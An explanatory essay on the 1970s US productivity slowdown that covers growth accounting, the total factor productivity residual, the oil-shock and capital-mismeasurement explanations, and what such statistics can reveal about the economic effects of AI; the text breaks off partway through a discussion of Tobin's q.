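# The 1970s productivity slowdown and what productivity statistics can show about AI progress

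## The productivity residual and its fall after 1973

In the quarter-century after 1948, output per hour worked in American business grew by almost 3 percent a year. After 1973 growth dropped to about 1 percent, and it did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s. Most other rich countries slowed at about the same time. Economists call this the productivity slowdown and have never agreed on its causes. Much of the disagreement concerns total factor productivity (TFP), a statistic that cannot be observed directly but that many economists use as a stand-in for technological progress.

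The statistic now matters to people judging the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) uses AI as a test case for how a new technology shows up in productivity figures, and suggests that any gains may arrive late, as they did with electricity and computers.

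### How economists calculate TFP

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Output here means real output: statisticians take spending in dollars and divide it by a price index, the deflator, to get a quantity. Labour productivity can rise for quite unremarkable reasons. A road crew with a second excavator moves more earth per hour, and nobody has had to invent anything. Economists call growth in capital per hour worked capital deepening. To set its effect aside they use TFP, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital input. (Official agencies and many older papers call it multifactor productivity.)

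TFP growth comes out of a subtraction known as growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into the contributions of labour, capital and whatever is left. Baily and Gordon (1988), in *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, trace the method to studies that Robert Solow and Edward Denison made in the 1950s. In slightly simplified notation it is

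*a* = *q* − *s* × *h* − (1 − *s*) × *k*

Here *q* is the growth rate of real output, *h* the growth rate of hours worked and *k* the growth rate of capital input, such as buildings and machines. Labour's share of income is *s*, and the share that goes to the owners of capital is 1 − *s*. The remaining output growth, *a*, is TFP growth, which economists also call the residual.

Using income shares as weights assumes that firms pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output. Suppose an hour produces $50 of output on average and earns a wage of $35, so that labour's share is 0.7. Under this assumption, adding one hour to every hundred adds $35 to output of $5,000, so 1 percent more hours yields 0.7 percent more output. Where pay differs from what an extra hour adds, the weights and the residual are both wrong.

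For example, if output grows 3 percent in a year, hours grow 1 percent and capital grows 4 percent, with income shares of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, then labour contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points of output growth and capital contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. The residual is 3 − 0.7 − 1.2 = 1.1 points. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2 percent. Capital per hour grows by 4 − 1 = 3 percent, so capital deepening contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, and the residual contributes the other 1.1.

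If statisticians overstated capital growth by one point and recorded 5 percent, the capital contribution would rise to 1.5 points and the residual would fall by 0.3 points to 0.8 percent, although nothing in the economy had changed. Overstating hours growth by one point would lower the residual by 0.7 points, and understating output growth by one point would lower it by a full point, so errors in output have the largest effect. An error that stays the same size from year to year lowers the residual throughout but cancels out of comparisons between periods, so mismeasurement can help explain a slowdown only if it got worse around the time the slowdown began.

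### What the residual contains

The size of the residual surprised the people who first calculated it. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz 1956) compared the American economy in 1944–53 with that in 1869–78. Net national product per head had roughly quadrupled. Labour and capital per head, combined with weights from the 1920s, had risen only about 14 percent, so output per unit of input must have risen some 250 percent. With weights from the 1870s, the rise was 175 percent, and productivity still accounted for most of the growth in output per head. Economists' theories of growth had long centred on capital accumulation, which here seemed to play a minor role. Because economists knew little about why productivity rises, Abramovitz called the figure "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

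He meant the phrase literally, and he listed things other than technology that the figure must include. A larger economy allows more specialisation, so size alone can raise output per unit of input. The labour force of the 1950s had fewer teenagers and old men than that of the 1870s, and an hour of its work probably produced more. Spending on education, health and research adds to future output much as a factory does, yet the accounts did not count it as capital. Almost four decades later, in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, Abramovitz (1993) called the residual a "grab-bag" and added to the list the gains from moving resources to better uses, such as farm workers taking more productive jobs elsewhere. Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teaching text on growth accounting, also mentions environmental regulation and the weather.

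Utilisation and measurement error also affect the residual, and both matter a good deal for the 1970s. Utilisation is how intensively firms use the workers and machines they already have. When demand falls, a factory runs fewer shifts but its machines stay in the capital stock, so output drops by more than measured input and the residual falls. Any mistake in measuring output, prices, hours or capital also ends up in the residual.

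The residual shrinks as economists measure inputs more carefully. It has no single true size, because it depends on what they count as an input. Abramovitz noted in 1993 that, on crude measures, TFP growth made up 83 percent of labour productivity growth between 1929 and 1982. Denison reached 44 percent after subtracting his estimates of the effects of education, the shift out of farming and scale. Jorgenson (1991), in *Productivity and Economic Growth*, distinguished 160 types of labour and 169 types of capital, weighted them by wages and rental prices, and attributed only 21.6 percent of output growth in 1947–85 to productivity. His figure is not directly comparable with Denison's, because it is a share of all output growth and Denison's is a share of growth in output per hour.

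Technology can also raise output without raising the residual. Growth accounting treats the sources of growth as independent so that their contributions can be added up, and Abramovitz thought this was its deeper fault. In his estimates for 1855–90, the decades of railways and steam, TFP grew by only 0.36 percent a year, and capital deepening accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in output per hour. He did not take this to mean that invention was unimportant, because in his view the inventions of the time came in the form of heavy equipment. Firms had to buy a great deal of it to use the new methods at all, so the resulting growth is counted as a contribution of capital.

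### The fall

The figures that economists have tried hardest to explain are those for American business outside farming. Baily and Gordon set them out as follows, in percent per year:

| | 1948–73 | 1973–79 | 1979–87 | 1973–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | 2.45 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| TFP, nonfarm business | 1.68 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| TFP, manufacturing | 2.03 | 0.52 | 2.56 | 1.68 |
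| TFP, nonfarm business outside manufacturing | 1.55 | −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

Output per hour doubles in about 29 years at 2.45 percent annual growth, and in about 83 years at 0.84 percent. If the earlier rate had continued, an hour of work in the United States in 1987 would have produced about a quarter more than it did. Pay growth also slowed. Baily and Gordon estimate that real hourly compensation in the business sector grew 0.3 percent a year over 1973–87.

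Subtracting the second row from the first gives a rough figure for the contribution of capital deepening, which was about 0.77 points a year before 1973 and 0.62 after. Capital deepening therefore accounts for about 0.15 points of the 1.61-point fall in the growth of output per hour, and the residual accounts for the other 1.46, or nine-tenths. For this reason the debate is about the residual, and capital enters it mainly through the suspicion that it was mismeasured. The industry rows show that manufacturing TFP grew faster after 1979 than it had before 1973, while TFP in the rest of nonfarm business declined for 14 years. Taken literally, that decline would mean that shops, banks and builders were slowly getting worse at their work. Baily and Gordon doubted parts of that picture, though they concluded that measurement errors were unlikely to explain more than about a third of the slowdown.

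Productivity growth also fell outside the United States. Estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, reproduced by Reed College, compare 1950–73 with 1973–87 in six countries. TFP growth fell from 2.14 to 0.50 percent a year in Germany, from 1.79 to 0.61 in France and from 1.20 to 0.23 in Japan, compared with a fall from 0.77 to 0.10 in the United States. Of the six, only Britain, which had just begun producing North Sea oil, maintained its rate. A cause specific to American law or schools would not easily explain the slowdowns abroad.

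The fall does not depend on the choice of method either. Jorgenson's accounting attributes little long-run growth to productivity, but it still shows TFP growth of minus 0.67 percent a year in 1973–79, compared with an average of 0.71 percent over 1947–85. Productivity growth fell by more than output growth did. Jorgenson attributed part of the fall to the aggregate method, which he thought was adequate for long periods but misleading for short ones. Shifts of output between industries lowered aggregate TFP growth by about half a percentage point a year over those six years. But the weighted sum of the industries' own productivity growth rates also turned negative.

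Later revisions to the data changed the levels, but the slowdown remained. In figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published about two decades after Baily and Gordon wrote, output per hour in private business grew 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1995.

### Denison's subtraction

Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution made the most painstaking attempt to account for the fall. He listed every influence on productivity he could quantify, estimated how much each had changed, and subtracted the changes one at a time. He published the results in 1979, and *Wachstumsprobleme der Arbeitsproduktivität*, Delapina's German-language review of the early research, goes through them item by item.

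Denison worked with national income per person employed in business, leaving out housing. It grew 2.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and then shrank by 0.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1976, a swing of nearly three points. Some things had in fact improved. Workers were better educated, which should have added 0.36 points, and a mixture of weather, strikes and demand pressure should have added 0.27. Those gains make the puzzle bigger, because something had to outweigh them as well. The drop to be explained was therefore about 3.6 points, and six causes went against it:

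| Cause | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Pollution control, workplace safety and crime | 0.40 |
| Fewer workers leaving farms and self-employment for better-paid jobs | 0.38 |
| Shorter average working hours | 0.30 |
| Smaller gains from economies of scale | 0.17 |
| More young and female workers, whom Denison counted as less productive on average | 0.12 |
| Slower growth of capital per worker | 0.12 |

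Together they come to about 1.5 points. Delapina puts the unexplained remainder at about 2.2 points, which is well over half of the drop and slightly more than the rounded figures give.

Denison then spent most of his article on causes he could not measure properly, and found most of them too small or too slow. Cuts in research spending and the ageing of factories and equipment could each account for 0.1 points at most. He attributed another 0.1 to higher energy prices, which other economists thought much too low. Patent applications had fallen by a fifth between 1971 and 1976, but patents were thought to trail the inventions behind them by about three years, so the decline in invention would have begun while productivity was still growing. Paperwork was a burden, but tax forms, the biggest part of it, had last changed substantially in 1963. Some complained that people no longer wanted to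 work, but Denison replied that a decline in the work ethic might well be a long trend and could hardly have happened suddenly in 1973. The same objection applied to nearly everything on his list, because the causes he believed in worked gradually and the slowdown was sudden.

Delapina doubted the precision of Denison's estimates, since each rested on rough assumptions and Denison was adding and subtracting tenths of a point. The objection is fair, but even if each of the six causes were 50 percent larger, together they would explain about 2.2 points and leave about 1.4 unexplained. The short period is a more serious weakness, because 1973–76 includes a deep recession. Denison's later estimates, which Reed College reports, run to 1982. They show TFP growth falling from 1.66 percent a year in 1948–73 to 0.08 percent in 1973–82, while the combined contribution of labour and capital rose. The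 later period still ends in a recession, which exaggerates the drop, but the effect is spread over nine years instead of three.

### When the mystery began

Norsworthy, Harper and Kunze (1979) dated the start of the unexplained slowdown to about 1965 rather than 1973. They could explain most of the slowdown of 1973–78 by weak investment, but almost none of an earlier one from about 1965 to 1973. By their estimates, the residual grew 2.16 percent a year in 1948–65, 1.21 percent in 1965–73 and 1.06 percent in 1973–78, so most of the fall in its growth rate came before the oil crisis.

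In his reply, printed with the paper, Denison estimated that firms were using their workers and equipment much less intensively in 1973 than in 1965, which lowered productivity growth between those years by 0.70 percentage points a year. With that effect removed, the paper's residual grew 2.10 percent a year before 1965, 1.91 percent from 1965 to 1973, and 1.06 percent from 1973 to 1978. (Denison had no estimate of utilisation for 1978 and assumed it was about the same as in 1973.) The total fall is just over a percentage point a year with or without the adjustment, but the adjustment moves its date from the 1960s to the years after 1973. The dating therefore depends on a judgement about how intensively firms were using workers and equipment in 1965 and 1973.

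In the same discussion, Martin Baily added up both stages of the slowdown that Norsworthy and colleagues had measured in private business. Capital accounted for 35 percent of the fall in labour productivity growth, changes in the workforce for 13 percent and unknown factors for 52 percent. He also questioned the labour adjustments, which assume that differences in wages reflect differences in productivity. He doubted that more schooling in the 1970s had raised workers' productivity as much as their pay implied. If he was right, education had raised productivity less than the accounts assumed, and adjusting for it had made the unexplained part of the slowdown look larger than it was.

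In a prominent account, *Survey of the Factors Contributing to the Decline in U.S. Productivity Growth*, Kendrick found that TFP growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1948–66 to 0.8 percent in 1973–78, and he assigned the whole two-point fall to specific causes. Slower advances in knowledge accounted for 0.6 points, smaller gains from moving labour and capital between uses for 0.5, weaker demand and lost economies of scale for another 0.5, and government regulation and poorer land for most of the rest. His unexplained item was minus 0.4 in both periods, so it did not contribute to the fall. He differs from Denison largely in his treatment of advances in knowledge. Denison left them in the residual, while Kendrick estimated them directly for the years after 1966, from the stock of past research spending, informal improvement and the speed at which new methods spread. He admitted that his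 estimates varied in quality and that some were speculative. Without the knowledge estimate, a good part of the fall is unexplained again, and the research figures behind that estimate are no closer to an observation of technology than the residual is.

### AI capability and the residual

Economists in the 1970s had no measure of technology independent of the residual, so they could not check whether invention had slowed after 1973 or whether something else in the residual had changed. Something like such a measure exists for AI. Researchers test AI capability, meaning what the systems can do when tested, and the results do not depend on the national accounts.

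A test score and the productivity residual are different quantities, and one can change without the other. A firm may leave a capable system unused, or use it to produce something that no price index captures. Spending on chips and data centres counts as investment, and Sytsma points out that this spending can raise labour productivity through capital deepening well before TFP responds, much as the railways did in the nineteenth-century economy that Abramovitz described. Conversely, a change in demand or an error in the capital figures can move the residual in a year when no AI system has improved. What connects AI capability to the residual, and how large and lasting would a change in capability have to be before it was visible there?

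## How the oil shocks could lower measured productivity

The oil shocks are an obvious possible cause of the slowdown because of their timing. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a cartel, pushed up the price of crude oil in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80. *Energy Price Shocks and Productivity Growth in the Japanese and U.S. Manufacturing Industries* (Berndt, Mori and colleagues, 1991) shows that the real price of energy roughly doubled for manufacturers in the United States and Japan between 1973 and 1975. In the same two years, TFP fell by 0.7 percent a year in American manufacturing and by 2.4 percent a year in Japanese manufacturing. But growth accounting in its usual form attributes almost none of the slowdown to energy, because energy is a small share of costs. Economists who blame oil have had to explain how it could have had a larger effect than that share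 implies.

### The cost-share objection

Growth accounting for a single industry often includes energy and materials as inputs alongside labour and capital, and compares all four with gross output, meaning all the goods that leave the factory. Each input is weighted by its share of total cost. As with wages, the method assumes that firms pay for energy what it adds to output, so energy's cost share also measures how strongly output responds to energy use.

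Suppose energy makes up 4 percent of costs and firms cut their energy use by 20 percent, with hours and machines unchanged. Output then has a one-time fall of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 percent. By comparison, TFP in nonfarm business in 1979 was about 10 percent below the level it would have reached at its 1948–73 growth rate. Even the 0.8 percent loss would not count as lower TFP in a calculation that includes energy as an input, because it would be attributed to the lower energy use.

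In a paper for a 1980 conference, Ernst Berndt examined energy's role in the productivity slowdown in American manufacturing. Energy made up about 1.5 percent of manufacturers' costs before 1973 and 2.1 percent in 1973–77. His data count only the fuel and power that factories buy. Studies that also count the crude oil going into refineries put the share at 4 to 5 percent, and Berndt and colleagues later gave about 4 percent for 1973 and 10 percent for 1981. Manufacturers' energy use grew by 1.8 percent a year in 1973–77, while their output grew by 1.0 percent. Multiplying the growth of energy per hour worked by energy's cost share gives a contribution to labour productivity growth of about 0.04 points a year in 1965–73 and about 0.05 in 1973–77. Labour productivity growth fell by a full point between the two periods.

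By the same calculation, the possible gains from cheap energy are also limited. Berndt quotes Herbert Simon, who asked in 1950 how much cheap atomic power would add to the American economy. Simon thought national income was unlikely to rise by more than 1 percent in the short run, but that the gain could grow over the years if people invested the extra income.

Expensive oil could do lasting harm in the same way, by reducing investment. When energy prices rise, firms buy fewer machines that use a lot of energy. Jorgenson expected damage of this kind, and compared the oil cartel to "a mild but persistent form of radiation". Berndt found little sign of it by 1977. Capital per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 2.5 percent a year after 1973, against 2.9 percent in 1965–73. When he adjusted the capital stock for idle capacity, growth after 1973 dropped to 0.9 percent, but he attributed this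 to weak demand, since the factories and machines were there. In any case, lower investment would slow capital deepening without lowering the residual.

Berndt proposed instead that output had grown too slowly to keep equipment and office staff busy. He built a model in which firms cannot cut either quickly when sales disappoint. The model predicted TFP growth of about 0.9 percent a year both before and after 1973, but in his data TFP growth had halved. He concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory explanation.

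### Dearer materials as lost technology

Another answer to the objection starts from incomes. Michael Bruno, who developed the theory partly with Jeffrey Sachs, argued in *Raw Materials, Profits, and the Productivity Slowdown* (1981) that a rise in the price of raw materials resembles a loss of technology. Suppose a firm makes 100 units of a product, sells each for $1 and buys 10 units of materials at $1 each, which leaves $90 for wages and profits. If the price of materials doubles and the firm changes nothing, $80 remains. Its workers and owners are as badly off as if materials still cost $1 but the machines made only 90 units.

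The machines still produce 100, though, and TFP depends on quantities. Bruno thought part of the explanation was how statisticians calculate value added, which is output minus the materials and energy used to make it. They value output and these inputs separately at base-year prices before subtracting, a method called double deflation.

Suppose the firm responds to the higher price by cutting materials from 10 units to 8, and its output drops to 97. At the old prices, real value added falls from 90 to 97 − 8 = 89, or by about 1 percent. At the new prices, it rises from 100 − 20 = 80 to 97 − 16 = 81. The firm's technology, hours and machines have not changed, but a statistician who uses the old prices will record a fall in TFP. The American national accounts of the period used the prices of a single year, which was 1972 in much of the research on the slowdown.

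A rise in the price of imported oil worsens an importing country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. Kehoe and Ruhl (2008), in *Are Shocks to the Terms of Trade Shocks to Productivity?*, show that in standard models such a change has no first-order effect on TFP when statisticians measure output by chain-weighted gross domestic product (GDP). Economists sometimes reason otherwise because they treat trade as a technology for turning exports into imports, so getting less oil for the same exports looks like a fall in productivity. Chain weighting compares each year with the next at the prices of both years. In the example of the firm, it would put the change in value added close to zero.

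A country makes 100 units of goods, exports 4 of them for 4 barrels of oil, and consumes the other 96 units and the oil. With every price at 1, its GDP is consumption of 100 plus exports of 4 minus imports of 4, or 100. If the price of oil then doubles, the country must export 8 units to get the same 4 barrels, which leaves 92 units to consume. At the old prices, consumption falls to 96, exports rise to 8, imports stay at 4, and GDP is still 100. The country's people are 4 percent poorer, although their labour and machines produce as much as before.

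A rise in the price of an import can therefore reduce real income without changing correctly measured TFP. The slowdown did not shrink when American statisticians adopted chain weighting in the 1990s, as it should have if double deflation at old prices had produced much of it. The later figures still show growth in output per hour falling by half after 1973.

Bruno's claims were much larger than this bias could support. In 1981 he attributed almost all of the slowdown in total productivity to the rise in raw material prices, based on estimates for the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. In *World Shocks, Macroeconomic Response, and the Productivity Puzzle* (1982), he compared ten industrial countries and blamed the price shocks in combination with contractionary economic policy. In the published version of the 1981 paper, Bruno (1984), he claimed that raw material prices explained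 "much of" the slowdown in manufacturing.

The cost-share objection does not apply to the effects of government policy, which do not depend on how much energy firms use. A government that fights oil-driven inflation by restraining spending leaves factories underused across the economy, which lowers the residual. But weak demand seems to explain too little of the slowdown. Baily (1982), in *The Productivity Growth Slowdown by Industry*, corrected for it and found that it accounted for roughly 0.22 points of a two-point fall in the growth of American output per hour. He also noted that demand collapsed far more severely in the 1930s, yet productivity had regained its 1929 level by 1934. In 1982, output per hour was still below its 1977 level.

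### Technical change that uses energy

Jorgenson proposed a mechanism by which high energy prices slow TFP growth year after year. Technical change lets a firm make the same output with fewer inputs, but it rarely saves on every input equally. Economists call it energy-using if it reduces energy use by a smaller proportion than it reduces inputs on average. An example is a new machine that halves the labour needed for a task but uses almost as much electricity as the old one. Such a machine cuts costs more when energy is cheaper.

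Jorgenson estimated a model with two linked equations. Leaving out the terms that do not involve energy, they are

*S* = *a* + *b* ln *p* + *c* *t*

*g* = *d* − *c* ln *p*

Here *S* is energy's share of costs, *p* is the relative price of energy, *t* is time in years and *g* is the growth rate of TFP. The coefficient *c* is the yearly drift in energy's share at constant prices, so a positive *c* means that technical change is energy-using. It appears in both equations because both come from one cost function, in which the effect of time on energy's share must equal the effect of the energy price on the rate at which costs change over time. So if energy's share drifts up at constant prices, a higher relative price of energy must lower TFP growth.

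Jorgenson fitted the model to annual data for 35 American industries, starting in 1958, and *c* was positive in almost all of them. *Energy Use, Technical Progress and Productivity Growth* (Berndt, 1990), a survey of the field, mentions similar results for manufacturing in nine rich countries. Berndt and a co-author obtained these without assuming, as Jorgenson did, that firms adjust their plant to new prices within a year. The National Academies' chapter *Electricity and Productivity Growth*, which draws on Jorgenson's work, uses the finding to interpret the decline in economic growth after 1973.

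Berndt still found the hypothesis hard to interpret, because the model represents technology only by the passage of time and he could not say which engineering changes lay behind the result. The effect is also probably too small to explain the whole fall in manufacturing TFP growth. If *c* were a tenth of a percentage point a year, a doubling of the energy price would lower TFP growth by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 points. Berndt and colleagues' figures show that TFP growth in American manufacturing fell by 0.59 points between 1958–73 and 1973–81, and that the real price of energy in 1973–81 averaged about twice its 1973 level. To explain the whole fall, *c* would have to be nearly 0.9 points a year. At that rate, energy's share of manufacturing costs would have risen from zero to 4 percent in under five years at constant prices, but it had stayed at 4 to 5 percent from 1947 to 1971. The effect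 may well be real, and larger in industries such as oil refining, but for manufacturing as a whole it is probably tenths of a point or less.

### Where productivity fell

If oil caused the slowdown, the industries that depend on energy should have slowed most. William Nordhaus of Yale tested this in a 2004 paper. Comprehensive official data by industry go back only to 1977, so he and Alexandra Miltner assembled their own series on output, prices and productivity for every industry from 1947 to 2001. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summarised the results in *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005).

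Comparing 1959–73 with 1973–95, Nordhaus found that productivity growth fell most in pipelines, automobile repair, and oil and gas extraction, where output growth also fell sharply. About two thirds of the total slowdown came from industries that the energy crises had hit, among them oil producers, pipelines, utilities, airlines and the motor industry. He concluded that the energy shocks set off the slowdown and that the industries most exposed to them slowed most.

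A pipeline needs much the same pipe and crew whether or not it is full, so when customers use less oil, its productivity falls almost in proportion. The high price of oil also made it worthwhile for drillers to go after poorer deposits, which took more labour and equipment per barrel. Baily noted that in copper mining, where prices were low, productivity growth sped up after 1973.

Baily studied the same question in 1982, using fewer years and broader industry groups, and found that oil could explain much less. The table shows the change in TFP growth between 1953–73 and 1973–81, after his correction for weak demand, which he did not apply to agriculture.

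| Industry | Change in TFP growth, points per year |
|---|---|
| Mining, including oil and gas | −5.1 |
| Public utilities | −3.8 |
| Construction | −3.7 |
| Trade | −1.8 |
| Railroads | −1.3 |
| Manufacturing | −1.2 |
| Other transportation | −0.9 |
| Finance and insurance | −0.6 |
| Agriculture | −0.4 |
| Real estate | −0.1 |
| Services | +0.2 |
| Communications | +1.1 |

Mining and utilities fit the oil explanation, although utilities also slowed for another reason. They had gained for years from building larger power stations, and by Baily's account those gains had mostly run out by the late 1960s. Construction does not fit, because its productivity began to collapse in 1968, five years before the embargo, and by 1981 was 34 percent below its peak. Trade does not fit either. Retailers and wholesalers produced about a fifth of business output, and growth in their output per hour slowed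 by 2.25 percentage points, so on a rough calculation they contributed nearly a quarter of the slowdown up to 1981. If energy explains two thirds of the slowdown, as Nordhaus estimates, other industries that oil does not explain could have contributed little, although his period runs 14 years longer than Baily's.

Baily used data on 20 manufacturing industries to test whether those that spent more on energy in 1973, relative to their value added, had larger productivity slowdowns. They tended to, but the correlation was barely statistically significant (a t-statistic of 2.1, where 2 is the usual threshold). Oil refining and chemicals had the largest slowdowns and spent nearly a fifth of their value added on energy. But the metals industry spent slightly more than either and slowed by about the average amount. Printing spent 2.5 percent and slowed more than papermaking, which spent 11 percent.

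Baily also asked whether the effort to save energy had diverted resources from production. Almost every industry used less energy in 1977 than its earlier trend implied, but the industries that saved most were not the ones whose productivity slowed most. He concluded that energy looked "more like an accessory and less like the prime suspect". An industry's capital intensity predicted its slowdown far better (a t-statistic above 6). He suspected that official figures had come to overstate the services of the capital stock, perhaps in part because expensive energy had made machines obsolete.

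At the meeting where Baily presented the paper, Nordhaus said he was not surprised, since other work also showed that energy was not responsible. Nordhaus's 2004 paper therefore reversed his earlier view. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because Baily's formal test covers factories that use energy, while many of the industries with the worst slowdowns in Nordhaus's paper produce or transport it. Baily's table also shows big slowdowns in those industries. But Nordhaus's two-thirds figure depends on which industries count as energy-affected. Motor vehicles, for instance, also faced new regulation in those years.

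### The dates

The weakest part of the oil explanation is its timing. In *The Recent Productivity Slowdown*, published a year before the embargo, Nordhaus (1972) reported that American output per hour had grown by 3.11 percent a year in 1948–55, 2.51 percent in 1955–65 and 1.88 percent in 1965–71. Annual growth had therefore already fallen by more than a percentage point. But by his estimates, which adjusted for the state of demand, productivity fell below its postwar trend only from 1969, and the shortfall was within the normal range of error.

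One explanation in 1972 was that the economy was shifting towards industries where productivity grows slowly. Nordhaus estimated that hours per unit of output had fallen by about 3.1 percent a year in manufacturing of nondurable goods such as food and paper, and by less than 1 percent a year in services. If a tenth of all output moved from nondurable manufacturing to services, aggregate productivity growth would fall by about 0.2 points a year, even if no industry's productivity growth had slowed.

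Baily checked the explanation ten years later and found that manufacturing's share of real business output had hardly changed, from 30.4 percent in 1948 to 30.7 percent in 1981. The movement of workers off farms, which Denison had also found to be slowing, mattered more. Even in 1980 an hour's work paid $4.53 in farming and $9.43 elsewhere, though part of the gap reflected skill. As fewer workers remained on farms, their movement to other jobs added less to growth. By the standard method, changes of this sort account for about 0.22 of the 0.71 points by which growth fell after 1965. For the fall of 2 points after 1973, Baily's two methods give 0.15 and 0.24 points.

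Other data also show the slowdown starting before 1973. In Berndt's figures for manufacturing, TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent a year in 1958–65 to 0.7 percent in 1965–73 and 0.3 percent in 1973–77, so the larger drop came first. Jorgenson's estimates for the whole economy, which the National Academies reproduce, are 1.80 percent a year for 1960–66, 0.08 percent for 1966–69, 0.78 percent for 1969–73 and 0.19 percent for 1973–79. Growth was lowest in the late 1960s, when energy was cheap. Denison noted that the slowdown and the oil shock coincide in annual data, but that in quarterly data the slowdown came slightly before the rise in oil prices. He objected to early dates for the slowdown because firms were operating near full capacity in 1965 and less so in 1973. That objection still applies to some of these figures, but not to the quarterly data.

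Defenders of the oil account reply that productivity slowed in many countries at about the same time. At the 1982 meeting Lawrence Klein called the coincidence too striking to be entirely accidental. Alan Blinder suggested that firms know the production methods close to the ones they use, and that in 1973 they had no methods ready for the new prices. The know-how from earlier times, when energy was more expensive, had "rotted away". Evidence from Japan partly supports the oil account. Berndt's survey dates the break in Japanese manufacturing to after 1973, with no earlier slowdown like the American one. But the second shock had almost no effect there. Japanese TFP grew by 1.42 percent a year in 1975–78 and by 1.36 percent in 1978–81, although real energy prices were rising by about 15 percent a year.

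If high energy prices held productivity back, productivity should have recovered when they fell. The price series in *Explaining Long Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy* climb with the OPEC shocks and collapse around 1986. Berndt found some support for a recovery, since productivity growth picked up from 1983, about when real energy prices began to fall. The improvement was clearest in manufacturing, which used far more energy than its share of the economy would suggest. But the rest of the economy had no such revival, and overall growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s, when oil had been cheap for most of a decade. Nordhaus's answer was that the effects of the shocks took that long to fade. He may be right, since firms replace buildings and heavy equipment slowly. But an explanation that allows lags of ten years or more will fit almost any date of recovery,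 and computers are a simpler candidate for explaining the growth of the late 1990s.

The oil shocks probably explain the sudden drop in productivity in 1973–75 and much of the weakness in energy production and transport. They probably explain little of the slowdown before 1973 or the long stagnation in trade and construction.

### An outside shock in the averages

Even the part of the slowdown that oil explains is enough to mislead anyone who reads TFP growth as a measure of technology. Berndt and colleagues put TFP growth in American manufacturing at 1.11 percent a year in 1958–73 and 0.52 percent in 1973–81. The second figure averages two years in which TFP fell by 0.70 percent a year and six in which it grew by 0.92 percent a year, closer to the earlier rate, so it does not show eight years of slow progress.

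Suppose a new technology, as useful as AI's admirers hope AI will be, had spread through American factories over those eight years and added 0.4 points a year to TFP growth. The oil shock lowered average growth by about the same amount, so the two effects would have roughly cancelled out. People who believed in the technology and people who thought it worthless could both have cited the figures. The opposite mistake was also possible. TFP growth in manufacturing rose by 1.6 points between 1973–75 and 1975–81 because the worst of the shock had passed, but people might have credited the increase to a new product launched in 1975.

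Data by industry can help distinguish the effects of an oil shock from those of AI. An oil shock should hit pipelines and refineries hardest, while an effect of AI should appear first in the industries that use AI most. But this evidence is slow to arrive and open to dispute. Baily, with eight years of data after the first shock, treated energy as a secondary cause. Nordhaus concluded 31 years after the embargo that energy was the main cause, using two decades of data and an industry series he had to help build.

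## What happens when the capital stock is measured wrongly

Baily's study of industries led him to suspect errors in the capital figures more than the price of oil as an explanation for the slowdown. A year earlier, in *Productivity and the Services of Capital and Labor* (1981), he had still given energy a leading role. He argued there that expensive energy had made many machines obsolete, but that statisticians kept counting them as before. Recorded capital input would then be too high and the residual too low. If he was right, American technology may have advanced at close to its old pace after 1973.

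### How statisticians build the capital stock

Statisticians estimate the capital stock from firms' yearly spending on new buildings and equipment, which they know fairly well, rather than by counting machines. In this calculation, called the perpetual inventory method, they convert each year's spending into a real quantity with a deflator, add it to the stock, and subtract an allowance for wear and retirement.

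Bosworth (1982), in *Capital Formation and Economic Policy*, describes the American version of the time. Government statisticians split investment into 34 categories and gave each a fixed average service life, which did not change with fuel prices or technology. They assumed that firms retired the items in a category at ages that followed a bell-shaped distribution between 45 and 155 percent of that life.

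Statisticians must also assume how a machine's contribution changes as it ages. They can assume that it works at full strength until it fails, that its services shrink by the same amount every year, or that they shrink fastest when it is new. Bosworth tried all three patterns on American business outside farming and housing. Each time, TFP fell 0.1 percent a year in 1973–80, compared with growth of 1.8 or 1.9 percent a year in 1948–67. The choice of pattern hardly changes the measured slowdown, as long as the pattern stays the same over time.

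The last step is to add up different kinds of assets. Economists weight each one by its rental cost, the amount a firm would have to pay to use it for a year. That cost covers interest, wear, and any fall in the price of new assets of the same kind. A $1,000 server with interest at 5 percent, wear at 30 percent and prices falling 15 percent a year has a rental cost of $500. A $1,000 building with the same interest, 3 percent wear and a price that rises 2 percent a year has a rental cost of $60. A dollar's worth of servers therefore counts about eight times as much as a dollar's worth of building, because a firm will buy the server only if it earns its cost back quickly.

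If recorded capital grows at *k* and the capital that firms really use grows at *k\**, then measured TFP growth *a* differs from true TFP growth *a\** as follows:

*a* = *a\** − (1 − *s*) × (*k* − *k\**)

As before, 1 − *s* is capital's share of income. Hulten, Robertson and Wykoff (1987) express Baily's argument with an equation of this kind in *Energy, Obsolescence, and the Productivity Slowdown*.

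Suppose firms buy 100 machines a year and each machine lasts ten years, so the stock is 1,000. The price of fuel jumps, and firms scrap every machine more than eight years old. They now have 800 machines, but the statistician still assumes a ten-year life and records 1,000. With a capital share of 0.3, measured TFP drops by about 0.3 × 20 = 6 percent, although each remaining machine works as well as before. If firms then go back to keeping machines for ten years, the true stock returns to 1,000 within two years, and measured TFP grows faster than true TFP until the stock has recovered.

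### Baily's use of the stock market

To test his idea, Baily needed a measure of capital that would respond to obsolescence, so he used stock market data. Tobin's *q* is the market value of firms divided by the cost of replacing their physical assets. If investors decide that half of a haulier's trucks burn too much fuel to be worth running, its share price and *q* fall, while the recorded stock of trucks stays the same. One series for *q* that Hulten and colleagues quote fell from 1.029 in 1973 to 0.747 in 1977.

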